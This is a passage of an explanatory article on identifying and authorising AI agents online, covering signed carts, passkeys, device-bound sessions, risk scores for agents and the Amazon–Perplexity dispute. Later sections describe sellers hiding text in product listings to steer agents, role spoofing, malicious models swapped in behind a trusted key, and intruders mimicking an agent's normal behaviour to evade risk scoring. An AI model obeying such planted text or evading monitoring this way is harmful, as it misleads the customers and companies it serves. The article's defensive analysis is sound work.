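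| The customer's approval of that cart and payment | The customer's device | Her key approved this purchase and not another one |

Before accepting the order, the shop checks that the cart is the one it signed, that the permission is still valid and that the approval came from a key linked to the customer. A thief with the customer's password, a residential proxy in her town and a copy of her browser fingerprint would fail the last check. The thief also couldn't reuse her approval of the shoes to buy a laptop.

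This protection works only where the shop requires the signature. If the shop also accepts orders with just a password and a familiar device, the thief will order that way. The process for registering a new key matters just as much, because customers who lose their phones will need one. If a thief can persuade a support tool to register another key, much as the Instagram attackers got reset links sent to their own addresses, every signature the thief makes with that key will be valid.

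A customer may not be present to approve a cart, for example when an agent buys concert tickets the moment they go on sale. For these cases, Google's design has the customer sign limits in advance, including price and timing, and the agent chooses within them. This is more convenient, but the signature proves only that the customer approved the limits. If she allowed up to $120 for running shoes, an agent that buys a poor pair for $119 has stayed within its permission.

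Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare and announced a month after Google's, is closer to Web Bot Auth and uses the same signature standard. The agent signs its messages to the shop, and each signature is specific to that shop and page and indicates whether the agent is browsing or paying. The agent can also pass along details that help the shop recognise a returning customer. The signature shows the shop that Visa recognises the agent. Google's cart approval gives better evidence that the customer agreed to a particular purchase, so a shop could reasonably want both.

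Neither signed requests nor bound credentials would have settled Amazon's dispute over Comet, because Amazon objected that it had not agreed to let the agent access its site. Nobody denied that Comet's users wanted the agent to shop for them.

### Passkeys and sessions tied to a device

People can sign logins with a passkey, a pair of keys made for one website. At login, the site sends a random number and the user's device signs it, usually after a fingerprint scan or PIN. The signature also covers the address of the site the browser is visiting, so a phishing page at another address can't obtain a signature that the real site would accept. The phishing sites that Lin and colleagues studied could collect a password and a browser fingerprint, but neither would get a thief past a login that required a passkey.

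Many passkeys sync between a person's devices through an Apple, Google or other account. This saves people from being locked out when a phone breaks, but it makes their passkeys' security depend partly on that account. A passkey that never leaves a hardware token avoids this risk but is easier to lose.

Passkeys protect the login, but malware can still steal the cookie that the site gives the browser afterwards. A device-bound session ties the cookie to a key held on the computer, in a protected chip if it has one. The site issues short-lived cookies, and the browser must sign a message with that key to get the next one. If each cookie lasts ten minutes, a thief on another machine loses access within ten minutes.

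Malware that stays on the victim's computer can still use the session, and so can an agent in the user's browser, with or without a specific instruction from the user. Both technologies show that the right device is taking part, so they don't help when the wrong person or program is using it. For a large payment, the bank should ask for a new signature on the payment itself instead of relying on an earlier login.

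### Risk scores for agents

Companies are also giving their own agents separate identities, so that an agent doesn't have to use an employee's account. Microsoft does this through Entra, its system for managing access to a company's software and data. In November 2025, it introduced a preview of access rules for agent identities. These rules can take into account which agent is requesting access, to what resource, and how risky the agent's recent behaviour looks. Warning signs include a sudden rise in sign-ins, repeated failed attempts and access to resources the agent doesn't normally use.

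This is risk-based authentication applied to an agent instead of an employee, but without the option of an extra check between allowing access and blocking it. A person with a doubtful risk score can enter a code or touch a security key. An agent has no phone and can't touch a key, and if it could complete the check by itself, an intruder controlling it could too. Microsoft's rules therefore block a risky agent.

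Blocking makes false alarms more disruptive. Suppose a company has 2,000 agents, an attacker controls four of them, and the company's rule flags three of those four and 1% of the rest. The company would block three compromised agents and about 20 harmless ones. An employee flagged by mistake would lose a minute entering a code, but a blocked agent stops working until somebody investigates, which could take hours.

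Agents' behaviour may also be harder to judge than people's. An employee's habits change slowly, but an agent given a new project may open hundreds of unfamiliar files within minutes. An intruder who knows what the agent normally does can stay within that pattern. Risk scores still help catch careless intruders, but strict limits on what each agent can access will also contain those who imitate its normal behaviour.

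A stable key can hide a change in the agent. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that someone could register an agent properly, build up a good reputation and then secretly replace its model with a malicious one while keeping the same key and name. They propose recording a cryptographic summary of the model, comparing the agent's behaviour with its past performance, and linking each agent to a responsible person through permissions that expire.

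The expiring permissions are the most convincing part of the design. Comparing behaviour has the same problems as recognising people by their habits, because a legitimate update can change how an agent behaves and a malicious model can imitate its predecessor until it attacks. Ramil and colleagues offer proofs that their design detects tampering under stated assumptions about the system.

### Adoption in late 2026

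Passkeys are the most widely available of these technologies, since all the major phones and browsers support them. Device-bound sessions are newer. Google has begun offering them in Chrome on Windows, but each website has to add support before its users benefit.

Some companies adopted signed agent requests before the standard was finished. OpenAI signs its ChatGPT agent's requests, Cloudflare checks signatures for the websites it protects, and Amazon's cloud division offers signing to developers who build browser agents. The August document is still a draft that expires in February 2027 unless it is updated, and it acknowledges that most web requests carry no signature. If Amazon is right about Muse, one of the world's largest technology companies released a shopping agent in September 2026 that didn't identify itself to Amazon, the largest online shop in the US.

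Google announced its payments protocol with more than 60 supporting organisations, including Mastercard, PayPal and American Express. Supporting a protocol is much easier than processing purchases with it, and the list doesn't show how many shops accept signed carts.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage common standards, open protocols and research on agent security and identity. In a related paper, NIST asked companies how they identify agents, limit their authority and keep records that link an agent's actions to a person. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but they could still give buyers one set of requirements to ask for. That would help because a shop that has to support a different scheme for every agent may not support any.

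### Valid signatures on bad decisions

Meunier and Major write that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. An agent with a valid key can, for example, sign a request to make a harmful purchase.

A seller could hide text in a product's description or photograph that leads the agent to choose that product. Role spoofing might even make the agent mistake the text for an instruction from its user. The agent's request would still carry a valid signature, because the attacker misled the key's holder instead of stealing the key. Educated Guesswork notes that Amazon or the browser could try to detect such text, but research on general defences has not been encouraging.

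Signatures can still limit the damage. If the customer has to approve the final cart on her own device, the agent can't complete the purchase alone, and the signed cart prevents anyone from changing the price or product afterwards. After a mistake, a bank could also use the signed records to see whether the customer approved the wrong item or the agent exceeded her limits, which would make it easier to decide who should pay.

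Her approval protects her only if she reads what she is approving. Suppose an agent makes 100 purchases a month and asks her to approve each one, but she reads only one cart in ten. She would miss nine in ten of the carts an attacker had manipulated, yet she would have signed them all. If the agent asked only about the five purchases that cost the most or went to a new address, she might well read them all. A shop or bank could enforce that rule in code, so that a misled agent couldn't decide which purchases were routine. Small thefts would then be easier to miss, but a monthly spending limit could cap the losses.

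Employees who approve agents for a whole company face a similar problem with more at stake. *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents* (Fadilpašić, November 2026) reported that criminals were impersonating AI agents to get into corporate systems, and warned readers to be careful which agents they approve. If an employee approves a fake agent, the company's system may give it valid credentials, and every later check would then correctly confirm that the company had approved it.

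A company can reduce this risk by letting only a few trained people approve agents and showing them who has verified each agent's publisher, since anyone can copy a familiar name and logo. New agents can start with little access that expires unless someone renews it. These precautions will slow down employees who want to try a useful tool, and some may give the tool their own password instead. A quick review for agents that can only read harmless information would make that less tempting.

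### Privacy and the power to refuse agents

Signing makes agents easier to track. The Web Bot Auth draft acknowledges that signing reduces anonymity and says that anyone who doesn't want an agent to be identified should use something else. It forbids tying a key to a particular human and recommends that a key represent a company, role or type of agent. If a million customers of one provider share a key, a shop learns little about any of them from it. But someone who runs a private agent with its own key may be the only person using that key, which would then identify their visits almost as well as their name.

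Signed purchases reveal more, because they have to link a customer to an order. The record that protects her in a dispute also shows what she asked for and what limits she set. Shops and banks already hold much of this information, but her original instructions could be more personal than the order. A shop needs proof that she approved the cart, but it usually doesn't need to see the conversation that led to it.

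The objection about control is harder to answer, because a site that can reliably recognise agents can refuse them for reasons unrelated to security. Educated Guesswork points out that Amazon earns money from sponsored products, which an agent can ignore in favour of what its user wants. It argues that users should be free to choose their own software, and that Amazon's reasoning would also justify banning browsers that block advertisements.

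Amazon's spokesperson, quoted by Constantin, compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which should act openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. According to MLex (2026), Amazon also argued, when it asked the court to reconsider, that site owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions and unintended consequences". Site owners do suffer some of the harm when an agent misbehaves. But Comet, unlike a delivery app that sends its own drivers, works inside the account of a customer whom Amazon has already agreed to serve.

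The appeals court concluded that banning Perplexity's agent "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman writes that site operators need the power to keep out hostile visitors but will claim more of it than they need. If they exercise that power by contract, he adds, ordinary people could break the rules of sites they visit without knowing it.

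Web Bot Auth leaves this choice to each site. Signing is optional, and the draft gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned visitors worse. Signing would become mandatory in practice if the largest sites refused unsigned agents or accepted only agents on an approved list. A companion draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a card on which an agent can state its identity, its purpose and how often it expects to visit. This would let a small developer introduce an agent without negotiating with every site, although a valid key doesn't prove that the stated purpose is true. Cloudflare, which helped write the signing standard, also sells the filtering that many sites use to decide which visitors to admit, so it has a commercial interest in how sites use the standard.

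Sites have the strongest case for requiring identification before payments, account changes and other actions where a mistake could be expensive for the customer or the shop. They have a much weaker case for requiring it to read a public product page. A shop could leave its public pages open to unsigned visitors and require a signed cart at checkout. This would protect the payment without letting the shop decide what software customers use to compare prices.
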